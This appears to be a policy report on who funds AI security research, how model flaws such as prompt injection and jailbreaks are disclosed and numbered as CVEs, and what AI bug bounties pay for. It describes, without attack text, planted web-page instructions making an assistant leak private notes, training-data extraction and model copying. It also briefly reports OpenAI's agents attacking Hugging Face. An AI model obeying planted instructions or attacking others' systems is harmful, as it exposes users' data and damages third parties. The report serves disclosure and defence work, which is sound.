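Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is smaller but focuses on academic research. Its 2026 call offered one- to three-year grants of up to $1 million, or from $1 million to more than $5 million for ambitious projects. It also offered computing, help from software engineers and credits for using leading companies' models, which could matter a lot to a university group that can pay its students but can't afford to run thousands of tests. Universities can charge no more than 10% for overheads, far less than many American ones charge the government, so they may have to cover some of these costs themselves.

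Like Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences mainly wants to understand why models learn the wrong goals and how to oversee very capable ones. A project on prompt injection could fit its call for proposals, which covers how models behave under pressure, but the applicant would have to argue that it does.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, comes closest to applying the economic argument directly. One selection criterion in its *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is whether a "market, coordination, or incentive failure" makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. Every philanthropist in this field would do well to ask that, because otherwise a donor may pay for a filter that a security company would have built and sold anyway.

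Smaller funders can change direction quickly. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* invited work on securing AI systems, including automated red-teaming, but said the programme was changing focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects in its next round. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made small grants since 2017, is closing. Its successor is starting with about $1 million and trying to raise more, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. A researcher who depends on either funder would have trouble promising a student three years of work.

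### Company money for outside research

AI companies also pay outsiders. OpenAI's nonprofit made 22 grants worth $7.61 million in 2024, according to Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, which uses the nonprofit's tax filing. Of that, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley each received $950,000 to study how to control AI much more capable than people. In February 2026, OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created and Renaissance Philanthropy administers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026).

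Other company grants fund the use of AI for security. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI launched a $1 million programme for using AI to defend computer systems, with grants in multiples of $10,000. The rules that Grantable quotes exclude offensive-security projects. That makes sense for a programme meant to help defenders, but most AI-specific security research consists of finding and testing attacks. Amazon's *Call for Proposals, AI for Information Security (Spring 2026)* also mainly covers the use of AI for security, such as detecting threats and responding to incidents.

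In 2025, Amazon sponsored a university contest in which five student teams built coding assistants meant to refuse dangerous requests, and five other teams attacked them. Amazon gave each team $250,000 and supplied the model that the defending teams built on. A contest like this trains students and tests defences against motivated attackers. It also lets the sponsor choose the model, the rules and what counts as winning.

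Some AI companies fund individual researchers through fellowships. Anthropic gives its fellows money, a mentor and computing power for research on subjects that include AI security, and they typically publish the results, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). OpenAI announced its own programme in April 2026. Fellows can learn things about a company's models that an outsider would struggle to discover. They may also hope to work for the company, which would give them a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

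In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also pooled money with several philanthropists to create the AI Safety Fund, which started with just over $10 million. The four companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum, their joint safety association, earlier that year. In its second round, the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The grants averaged roughly $460,000.

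Judging by the titles, only one of the 11 projects, FAR.AI's study of the gap between safety measures and adversaries, is mainly about attacks on language models. Another, on automated red-teaming for biological risks, may involve jailbreaks. Some of the others measure whether AI can help people hack, and some look for AI agents that are scheming against their users. So although the pooled fund solves the free-riding problem in principle, it has paid for very little AI-specific security research.

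The fund may not pay for much more research. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says that the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems. The whole fund, including the philanthropists' contributions, is about the size of the grant that Coefficient Giving made to start an institute for mathematicians interested in AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation.

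### Who chooses, who publishes and who grants access

The AI Safety Fund originally had some distance from its sponsors. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, administered it independently, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The companies whose products researchers might find flaws in now run the association that manages the grants. Outsiders therefore have less reason to trust that proposals won't be rejected because they could embarrass those companies, though this doesn't show that any have been.

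A typical Coefficient Giving grant needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated by established experts, because it can't evaluate more applications. Schmidt Sciences uses outside reviewers as well as its own staff. Outside review is slower and can favour fashionable topics, but it reduces the effect of one person's misjudgment.

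The table compares the main arrangements. Its entries are judgements about what usually happens, and the terms of a particular grant can be different.

| Form | Source of money | Freedom to publish | Access to models | Staying power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Governments, foundations and companies | Usually high | Open models and ordinary paid access, with limited computing | Professors stay for decades; students and grants don't | Hard to turn a result into a product |
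| Nonprofit research institute | A few large donors, sometimes companies | High, unless special access comes with conditions | Similar to a university, sometimes with special access | Good while the main donor keeps renewing | Dependence on that donor |
| Nonprofit that keeps shared tools or lists | Government contracts, members, sponsors and volunteers | High, since publishing is the purpose | Needs little | High for MITRE; less certain where volunteers do the work | Mostly records attacks that others found |
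| Company grant or fellowship | One developer | Often public, depending on the terms | Potentially the best | Lasts while it suits the company | The company chooses the subjects |
| Pooled industry fund | Several developers, sometimes with donors | Meant for independent research | A grant doesn't guarantee it | Uncertain once the first money runs out | Sponsors may have to fund criticism of themselves |

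The best work often combines several kinds of institution. Zou's project had researchers from a university, computing from a nonprofit and two co-authors from Google DeepMind. The Go experiments involved two universities and a nonprofit. Each partner can provide what another lacks, but working together makes it harder to tell who is independent of whom.

### Do funders and model access steer the findings?

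Funders steer which subjects people study. Coefficient Giving said its 21 areas were biased towards those its evaluators knew, and were not meant as an objective list of the most important ones. Researchers need money, so many will choose a topic from the list. One organisation holds over half of the estimated philanthropic money, so a subject its staff find uninteresting may get very little.

The number of people making these decisions is also small. The 11 funders in the bulletin have just over 100 full-time AI safety staff between them, 70 of them at Coefficient Giving. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that a "tiny number" of advisers have to vet most of the money. It is a recruitment post, so its author had a reason to make the job sound important, but the staff numbers support the claim.

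Some of the donors also have financial ties to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, who gave to the AI Safety Fund and pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. The OpenAI Foundation has promised at least $1 billion over a year for causes including AI resilience, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Its resilience programme covers defending critical systems and keeping models under human control, according to its *Resilience in the age of AI*. The foundation also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it could lose money if a study it pays for finds a serious flaw in ChatGPT.

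In medicine, who pays for research probably affects what researchers find. A 2017 Cochrane review led by Andreas Lundh found that drug and device studies paid for by manufacturers were about 27% more likely to report favourable results than other studies. There seems to be no comparable review for AI security.

Attack research is probably harder for funders to distort, because others can try a claimed attack and see whether it works. Company ties also don't always lead to favourable results. Zou's paper reported attacks that worked well on Google's model, even though two of its authors worked for Google. A claim that a defence works is much easier to get wrong, because the researchers may have tried only weak attacks. Funding is therefore most worrying when a company pays for a study that concludes the company's product is safe.

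Bias could also run in the opposite direction. A donor who gives because they fear an AI catastrophe may be more impressed by alarming results than reassuring ones, while a company usually prefers reassuring ones. Having both kinds of funder therefore helps somewhat, but neither has much reason to pay for a dull finding, such as that an attack rarely works in practice, even though such findings matter a great deal when deciding how much to spend on defences.

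Access to models may be a more serious problem than money. Researchers can study an open model without anyone's permission, and Zou's attacks show that they can learn something about closed models this way. But the 2% result for Claude 2 shows that what they learn may not transfer. To find out whether a product is secure, they usually have to test it directly, and its developer decides who may do so and how much they can see.

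Special access can make much deeper research possible. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An outsider could hardly have done this without OpenAI's cooperation. Redwood's large grant comes from Coefficient Giving, so it has less reason to fear losing its income if it criticises OpenAI, but it could still lose the chance to do the next investigation.

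A funder can reduce this problem by paying for access without controlling it. Schmidt Sciences' credits, for example, let researchers test leading models without asking a developer for a research grant, though the developer can still close their accounts.

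## Why is a flaw in a model harder to disclose than a software bug?

Coordinated disclosure works well when one company owns the faulty product, can reproduce the fault and can repair it. Most software bugs meet these conditions, but a flaw in a model often doesn't, because several developers' models may have it, it may appear only some of the time, and there may be no known way to remove it.

Two made-up examples show the difference between a software bug and a flaw in a model. In the first, a programmer at an AI company leaves out a permission check, so customers can open each other's saved chats. In the second, a researcher hides instructions in a web page and asks an AI assistant to summarise the page. In 30 of 100 trials, the assistant sends the user's private notes to a stranger. Assistants built on three other developers' models do the same about as often.

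### From finding a flaw to fixing it

One trial is enough to find the missing check, because another customer's chats either open or they don't. The notes leak only some of the time, so the researcher has to measure how often. If they leak in 30 of 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%. The rate could also change with the page's wording, the model's version or the tools the assistant can use.

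People expect models to make some mistakes, so a single failure may not be worth reporting. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, give the example of a spam filter. Telling its maker about one missed email is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed emails may call only for new training data. But an easy method for getting past the filter is worth reporting. Some failures, probably including sending private notes to a stranger, are unacceptable even once. Even then, the developer needs to know whether the failure happens 30% or 0.03% of the time to decide how urgent the problem is.

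The finder then has to decide whom to tell. In *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), the CERT Coordination Center describes disclosure as repeatedly asking what to do about a vulnerability and whom else to inform, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. The finder would report the missing check to the company's security team, but the leaked notes to four developers and every company that has built a similar assistant on their models.

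CERT/CC once published a warning that attackers can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its errors. The flaw had no obvious vendor, because the inventors of the method hadn't put it in anyone's product and CERT/CC couldn't know which products used it. The guide's web edition points out that publishing another paper wouldn't fix the systems already in use.

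Having several vendors doesn't always make disclosure this hard. In 2023, the security company Trail of Bits discovered that graphics chips from several makers left data in memory, where another program on the same device could read it. The data could include a language model's answers. CERT/CC began coordinating with the chip makers that September, and the researchers published in January 2024. They had a short list of companies to contact, and each company could work on its own chips or drivers. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, someone who finds a flaw in several models can now reach CERT/CC through the shared FLARE-AI form. However, CERT/CC can't supply a fix if nobody has found one.

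The company then verifies the report. An engineer can reproduce the missing check on the first attempt. An engineer who tried five times to reproduce the leaked notes would see no leak about 17% of the time, if the trials were independent, and might reject a valid report in good faith. The developer may also have changed the model since the finder tested it. Cattell and colleagues note that users of hosted models often can't see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a problem after the developer has fixed it. This makes it hard to settle whether the flaw ever existed.

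Engineers also have less time to run a hundred trials than they used to. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, people who handle reports of ordinary software bugs said their workload had risen sharply as AI tools found more bugs. Many of the reports were duplicates or false alarms. The program has responded with a pilot for AI companies that find bugs in other people's software. The *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires these companies to provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding and state as clearly as they can which versions are affected. These requirements are reasonable for the missing check, but for the leaked notes, "reproducible" would have to mean that somebody else gets a similar rate, and there may be no version without the flaw.

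To fix the missing check, a developer adds it and confirms that it works. To try to stop the leaks, a developer could retrain the model, filter what it reads or prevent the assistant from sending messages. Suppose the notes leak less often after retraining, in 20 of 100 trials. A difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten even if retraining had done nothing. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, the developer would need about 300 trials without a leak. Even at a rate of 1%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

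Those tests would also cover only the wording the researcher reported. Removing the assistant's ability to send messages would be more reliable, but customers might have bought the assistant for that ability.

Once the company has fixed the missing check on its own servers, it can publish the details with little risk. But if a researcher publishes the text that makes assistants leak notes, criminals can use it against every assistant that still has the flaw. A researcher who waits until all four developers have a complete fix might never publish.

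### Which of CSET's four differences still hold?

In *Securing AI*, published in March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, CSET identified four ways in which vulnerabilities in machine learning tend to differ from those in ordinary software. Patches are costly and fix only part of the problem, many systems are inherently vulnerable, a flaw may be specific to one user, and attacks often fail outside the laboratory. The first two still describe the AI systems of 2026 well, but the other two need more qualification.

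Patches for models still fix only part of the problem, as Deep and colleagues' tests of prompt injection defences showed. But they are now often easy to deliver, because most people use leading models through hosted services. CERT/CC observes that such services can usually update most customers quickly, as Microsoft did once it had a fix for EchoLeak. If people can download a model, however, its developer can't make them stop using an old copy.

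Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that CSET was also right that many systems are inherently vulnerable, at least to prompt injection. CSET expected this vulnerability to shift responsibility for security from vendors to users. That seems right for a business that deploys an agent, because the business decides which mailboxes and files the agent can reach. It is less true of someone using a consumer chatbot, who controls little besides what they type and which accounts they connect.

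CSET expected developers to tailor models to each person, which would make many flaws specific to one user. Today millions of people share the same hosted model, so a flaw in it can affect all of them. But their assistants still have different instructions, tools, stored memories and connected files. The model that leaked the notes, for example, would be harmless in an assistant that had no notes. So CSET's point now applies more to the products built around a model than to the model itself.

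CSET's claim that attacks are brittle has held up worst. When CSET wrote, much of the research was about fooling image classifiers, and an altered road sign may not fool a classifier in different light or from another angle. Text in an email arrives exactly as the attacker wrote it, and an attacker who fails can try again. Repeated attempts worked well in the US institute's hijacking tests. Individual attacks can still be brittle, since one that works on one model may fail on another or stop working after an update. But this protects users less when an attacker can have a program generate new attempts.

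This makes one of CSET's recommendations harder to follow. CSET wanted people who find flaws to include working exploits more often, because people who run an AI system may not be able to tell whether it is vulnerable without trying the attack. That was fairly safe when the exploits were mostly useful as warnings, but if they also work in practice, publishing them helps attackers as well as defenders.

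### Can a model flaw have a CVE number?

Security teams track ordinary vulnerabilities by CVE number, so an obvious improvement would be to number flaws in models too. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021), at Carnegie Mellon, the home of CERT/CC, explored this in a thought experiment in *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*. They considered numbers for learning algorithms and for trained models, and went through each stage of handling a vulnerability, from discovery to response. They thought the numbers could connect academics, who knew about the flaws, with the people running the systems, who often didn't.

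Flaws in models can be hard to fit into the CVE system because a CVE number is supposed to identify a vulnerability in a product or protocol, not a whole category of weakness. A bug that lets a company's customers open each other's chats is clearly a vulnerability in a product, but the fact that language models sometimes obey text in web pages sounds more like a category.

Early decisions about which model flaws should get CVE numbers were inconsistent. Cattell and colleagues describe two security products that researchers attacked in 2019. Proofpoint's email filter received a CVE number because outsiders could build an imitation of it from the scores it gave messages. Cylance's malware detector had a weakness that let malicious files through, but that weakness never got a CVE number, even though CERT/CC published a note about it.

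In January 2025, a CVE Program group was drafting clearer guidance on when flaws in AI should get CVE numbers, according to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). By October the group had a draft playbook covering prompt injection, among other problems. Its members told the program's board that most issues arise in applications that use models rather than in the models. The title of NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* states a stronger version of that position.

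Numbering applications makes practical sense because an application has an owner, and somebody can change what it is allowed to do. EchoLeak's number, for instance, is assigned to Microsoft 365 Copilot, not to the model inside it. But if forty applications leak notes because they use the same model, forty separate numbers could hide the common cause, and nobody would have a number to cite when asking the model's developer whether its next version is better.

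The CVE Program's latest *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026. A numbering authority is an organisation that may issue CVE numbers, often the vendor itself. Under these rules, it can't refuse a number solely because the technology is AI. It should issue one whether or not a fix exists, and should lean towards issuing one if it can't decide after a reasonable effort. A vendor therefore can't dismiss the leaked notes just because they involve a model or because it has no patch.

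But under the rules, getting past a detection or protection technique that is "inherently imperfect" shouldn't normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. The clause isn't specifically about AI, but a vendor could use it to refuse CVE numbers for many jailbreaks by arguing that everyone knows safety filters sometimes fail. The argument would be weaker for the leaked notes, because a stranger has obtained private data, a harm that the CVE system has always covered.

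Even if the four developers agree that the leaked notes are a vulnerability, they still have to work out how many numbers to issue. Products that share vulnerable code must share a number, and those that don't should normally get their own. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own number if there is a secure way to use it, and they all share one if there isn't.

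So the number of CVEs could depend on whether anyone can build a secure assistant on today's language models, which is one of the field's main unsolved questions. People who think careful designers can keep untrusted text away from private data would blame each careless application, while people who think this is impossible would blame the model.

The rules also give finders a small incentive to publish early. The vendor usually gets the first chance to decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses to give it a CVE number or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a higher authority in the CVE Program must decide. If the flaw is still secret and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to go through a dispute procedure.

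A CVE number gives a customer something specific to ask its supplier about, which could matter a lot in AI, though the number doesn't make anything safer by itself. Dempsey and Grotto argue in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* that too many organisations adopting AI are oblivious to its vulnerabilities, and that applying existing disclosure policies to AI would make them more aware.

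### A disclosure process designed for models

Cattell and colleagues think the existing system needs more than new numbering rules. They propose coordinated flaw disclosure, which would also cover problems that don't involve an attacker, such as bias. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. This definition is narrower than the usual meaning in one respect, because it depends on what the vendor has written about its product.

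The vendor would state its intent as precisely as possible in an extended model card, a public document describing what a model is for and where it fails. In one example, the maker of a malware detector promises a false alarm rate of 0.001 and a miss rate of 0.1 for each customer with more than 100 devices. The card would also list known problems that the vendor can't or won't fix within the next year. If a product combines a model with filters, a system card would cover the combination, so the vendor could admit that the model produces hate speech while promising that the product blocks it.

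A developer might promise in the note-taking assistant's card that the assistant will send private notes to strangers in fewer than one in 10,000 page summaries. Thirty leaks in 100 trials would break that promise, so nobody would need to argue about whether the behaviour was a "vulnerability".

The finder would submit sample inputs with the outputs the model shouldn't have produced. The vendor would check that the samples support the report, then decide whether the samples violate the card. The vendor could ask for more data, or reject the report if the samples seem unrepresentative. A finder who disagreed could appeal to an independent panel.

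The panel is useful because often only the vendor can test a claim properly. Suppose a finder reports 30 failures from a hundred carefully chosen pages. The vendor might have confidential records showing that failures are extremely rare in normal use, and the panel could look at those records without publishing them. An average over normal use would be the wrong measure for an attack, though, since an attacker will choose the worst page. Cattell and colleagues expect finders and vendors to settle most reports themselves, as they do with software bugs.

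They also want automated verification. A computer would run the finder's samples to confirm that the flaw exists, then rerun them regularly after the vendor accepts the report, because a flaw fixed in one version can return in the next. The vendor could also add the samples to its training and test data, but it shouldn't use the same samples for both. A model trained on the reported pages might pass every retest and still leak notes when it reads a slightly different page, so the panel would need to keep some examples secret.

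Vendors could also weaken the system by promising very little. A sample model card entry from Cattell and colleagues reads "This is an LLM with no protections" and puts prompt injection out of scope. Their "common use" clause partly addresses this. If enough people use a general-purpose model for something its card doesn't mention, the vendor would have to add that use and accept reports about it. A vendor then couldn't claim that it never meant its popular chatbot to read web pages. It might still be able to list prompt injection as a known problem that it can't fix within a year, although customers would at least have that admission in writing.

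In August 2024, 495 hackers at the DEF CON security conference tested a version of the idea on OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Representatives of OLMo's safety programme decided which reports would earn cash and lead to changes in the model's documentation. A successful report could therefore help users by giving them a more accurate description of the model, even if the model itself didn't improve. A company selling its model would probably contest more of the reports than a nonprofit that had volunteered for the exercise.

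### How long should a finder wait before publishing?

The usual way to stop a vendor from delaying forever is to set a deadline. CERT/CC has traditionally published vulnerabilities 45 days after first contacting the vendor, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, made 90 days a common standard. Vendors often don't bear all the harm a vulnerability causes, so without a deadline they tend to take longer than would be best for everyone. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu made this argument formally in 2008.

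There is also evidence that publishing vulnerabilities gets vendors to patch them sooner. In 2010, Arora, Telang and two colleagues compared how quickly software vendors had released patches before and after vulnerabilities became public, using records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus. After publication, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to more severe vulnerabilities. The effect is large, but the study wasn't an experiment, so some of the difference could come from which vulnerabilities became public.

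Suppose a vendor would take an average of ten weeks to patch a secret vulnerability, with the same chance of finishing each week. If publication makes that chance two and a half times as high, the average falls to about four weeks. Publication then reduces the total damage to users as long as attackers do less than two and a half times as much damage per week once the details are public.

If nobody knows how to fix a flaw, publishing it can't speed up a patch, and any extra damage from publication continues. This is the main argument for restraint in disclosing flaws in models. Evidence from ordinary software doesn't refute it, because the vendors in the 2010 study generally knew how to write a patch.

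Publishing a flaw can help people protect themselves even when there is no fix. Someone who learns that an assistant can leak private notes can disconnect the notes. A company can stop its agents from sending messages, and a rival developer can check its own product. This is a good reason to warn the public about prompt injection, since the people at risk can often act on the warning. It is a much weaker reason to publish a jailbreak that helps someone write fraudulent letters, because the victims can't change the settings of the chatbot the fraudster is using.

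Keeping a flaw secret is also less useful if attackers are likely to find it anyway. The person who finds it can't know this for certain, but an attack that took an afternoon to discover is unlikely to stay secret for long.

On 11 July 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities found a way to make ChatGPT repeat passages from its training data. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 passages, some containing people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later, on 28 November.

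By early December, ChatGPT was refusing the kind of request the researchers had used. But they had warned that blocking one attack is much easier than fixing the cause, which is that the model has memorised some of its training data. In January 2024, researchers at Dropbox reported that variations of the attack still worked, and OpenAI blocked those too. The three-month deadline gave OpenAI time to respond, but not enough time to remove the memorised data from the model.

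In the other case, Carlini and a group that included an OpenAI researcher found that they could copy part of a commercial language model by sending it queries. They recovered the whole final layer of two of OpenAI's smaller models for less than $20. They got OpenAI's approval first and deleted the data afterwards. They also warned every company they knew to be vulnerable and some others that might be open to a variation of the attack. At OpenAI's request, they left one figure for the size of a larger model out of their paper.

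By the time the paper came out in March 2024, OpenAI and Google had changed their services to make the attack harder. The attack relied on detailed information that the services gave customers, so the companies could restrict that information without retraining their models, although some customers lost a useful feature. The companies also had a strong reason to act because the attack copied their own property, whereas the contact details that ChatGPT had memorised mostly belonged to people with no connection to OpenAI.

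These cases suggest that a 90-day deadline is reasonable when a developer can block the information or access that an attack needs. When the cause of the flaw is in the model, a fixed deadline is still useful for getting the developer to add whatever protection it can, but the flaw may still be there when the deadline passes.

Finders can also publish in stages. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces within a week that it has reported a vulnerability, naming the vendor and product but giving no technical details. Someone who discovered the leaked notes could similarly name the affected assistants, give the 30% rate and tell users to disconnect private files, while sending the text of the attack only to the developers. But then nobody else could check the claim, and a developer could deny it. An independent panel like the one Cattell and colleagues propose could run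 the attack privately and confirm the result.

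## What do AI companies accept, pay for and fix?

The largest AI companies pay outsiders for some AI-specific flaws, mainly those that let an attacker harm a customer or take the company's property. They rarely pay for jailbreaks except in private programmes, whose participants must keep the results secret. Many smaller companies offer no way to report a flaw.

### What 264 policies cover

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 companies that sell AI products handle reports from outsiders. Of these companies, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, 8% gave little more than a contact address, and 36% had no reporting channel. Only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI.

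They took the companies from product lists that the research firm Gartner publishes for software buyers. To find each company's policy, they checked bounty platforms, a directory of security contacts, search engines and the company's own website. They may have missed a few policies, but a researcher with a flaw to report would probably have missed them too.

Piao and colleagues looked more closely at the policies of the 48 companies that mentioned AI risks. They cut the relevant passages into 422 pieces, each making one point, and labelled each piece by theme. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 pieces to check whether the labels depended on who applied them. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One of them then labelled the rest.

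The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some of the flaws they mentioned.

| Flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model copying (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Evasion (adversarial examples) | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
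| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Only ten policies mention model copying, so the 90% acceptance rate that Piao and colleagues report represents nine policies. Ten companies, fewer than 4% of the sample, explicitly accept reports of prompt injection.

This pattern roughly fits the economic argument. Companies nearly always accept reports of model copying, which takes their own property, and usually exclude jailbreaks, which mostly harm outsiders. But they also gave practical reasons for excluding flaws. Eight wanted evidence of real harm, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five wouldn't accept problems that testers couldn't reproduce reliably. All three objections apply to many jailbreaks, so it's unclear from the policies whether these practical concerns or self-interest mattered more.

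Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups. They called 46 proactive for explaining how they would treat AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, gave testers detailed guidance, while 29 only added AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, which then included OpenAI, sent AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing.

Another 115 companies had policies that didn't address AI flaws, though 49 of them used a bounty platform whose forms let finders select such flaws. Of the remaining 103, seven refused reports about AI and 96 had no channel for any kind of report. Piao and colleagues called all 103 restrictive, which makes them sound more hostile than they were.

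A company may fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has no rules about such flaws in its policy, but it fixed and published an advisory about a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code.

### Do the policies match real incidents and research?

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures. They started with 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 and kept about 320 that involved companies in their sample. About 41% of these concerned discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems.

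This doesn't prove that companies are guarding against the wrong things. The database depends on news coverage and public submissions, and a chatbot's racist remark is more newsworthy than a data leak that a company quietly fixed. A bounty may also be a poor way to deal with racist remarks, since engineers learn little from another example about how to prevent the next one.

To compare companies with academic research, Piao and colleagues used papers from four security conferences (260 according to their abstract, 359 according to their text). Academics had often studied an attack for years before companies mentioned it. In 2016, researchers published the first attack that copied a model, but no company said it accepted reports of model copying until 2023, when Google and Microsoft did.

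Companies seem to have reacted faster to prompt injection, though some of the evidence is doubtful. Piao and colleagues write that Asana, which makes project management software, accepted reports of it in 2020. That date is probably wrong, because Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022. Companies may also have accepted some of these reports under general rules that did not yet mention AI.

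### What the largest programmes pay for

Piao and colleagues followed policies up to August 2025, and the largest companies have changed theirs since. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that can cause harm even if they aren't ordinary security vulnerabilities. It covers attacks in which planted text makes a victim's agent leak sensitive information or take another harmful action, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. The highest reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

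The made-up assistant's leak of private notes, which happened in 30 of 100 trials, wouldn't qualify. OpenAI's threshold makes reports easier to check. An engineer who tries an attack five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once if its success rate is 50%, compared with 83% if the rate is 30%. But an attack below the threshold can still be very dangerous. At a 30% success rate, someone who sent a hostile email to 1,000 users could hijack about 300 assistants. It might be better to pay less for unreliable attacks than to exclude them, or to measure how often at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

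OpenAI's older bounty, for ordinary security vulnerabilities, pays much more. In November 2026, it raised the usual maximum for critical vulnerabilities in its main products to $30,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Exceptional findings can earn $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses for good reports and regular contributors. OpenAI can move reports between the two programmes, so the reward for a hijacked agent may depend heavily on which programme handles the report.

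Anthropic limits its public bounty to flaws in its code and infrastructure. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, though it asks people to report them by email.

Google pays mainly according to what an attacker achieves. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced Google's dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. Google pays for attacks that change a victim's account or leak their data, but not for a prompt injection or jailbreak merely because it works, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The basic reward is up to $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data in a major product such as Gemini, and up to $15,000 for leaking sensitive data.

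By then Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products. That is less than 4% of the $12 million it paid in bounties in 2024 alone, and slightly less than the average grant in the second round of the industry's AI Safety Fund.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers up to $30,000, but only $8,000 for a critical flaw classed as "inference manipulation" (changing how a model responds to a particular request). An incomplete report earns a tenth of the full amount. Microsoft doesn't normally pay for prompt injections that affect only the attacker, or for types of vulnerability that it is already trying to fix more broadly. The second exclusion gives Microsoft a lot of discretion, because it could cover prompt injection as a whole.

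Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, runs a bounty called 0DIN that pays for flaws in other companies' products. The *Program Scope* for models lists $500 to $1,000 for an ordinary jailbreak and $15,000 for extracting a model's weights. The *Program Scope* for applications lists $1,000 to $5,000 for making an assistant reveal data, and up to $15,000 for making it run an attacker's commands. A finder can therefore be paid for a jailbreak that the developer's public bounty excludes, but 0DIN can't fix another company's model.

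| Programme | Does it pay for hijacked assistants? | Does it pay for jailbreaks? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, if the attack works at least half the time | In a private programme about biology |
| Anthropic | If the report shows a flaw in its code or infrastructure | In a private programme about biology |
| Google | Yes, if the attack affects a victim's account or data | No |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes, if the attack affects someone besides the attacker | Not normally |
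| 0DIN | Yes, in listed products | Yes, usually $500 to $1,000 |

Across all companies, Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for other vulnerabilities, nine usually paid more and four paid less. But none paid more for an AI flaw than for the most serious ordinary vulnerability.

### Private bounties for jailbreaks

In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google gave some reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its harm hard to judge. It is also hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. The first reason is weak when the user wants help to harm someone else, because the victim won't be in the session. The second is a real difficulty, since a small change in wording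 can make an old jailbreak look new.

OpenAI and Anthropic avoid much of this difficulty by telling testers in advance what a successful jailbreak has to do. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that works reliably across many kinds of request. The tester has to use it to get detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats. Anthropic gives accepted testers free access to a model with its current safeguards in place.

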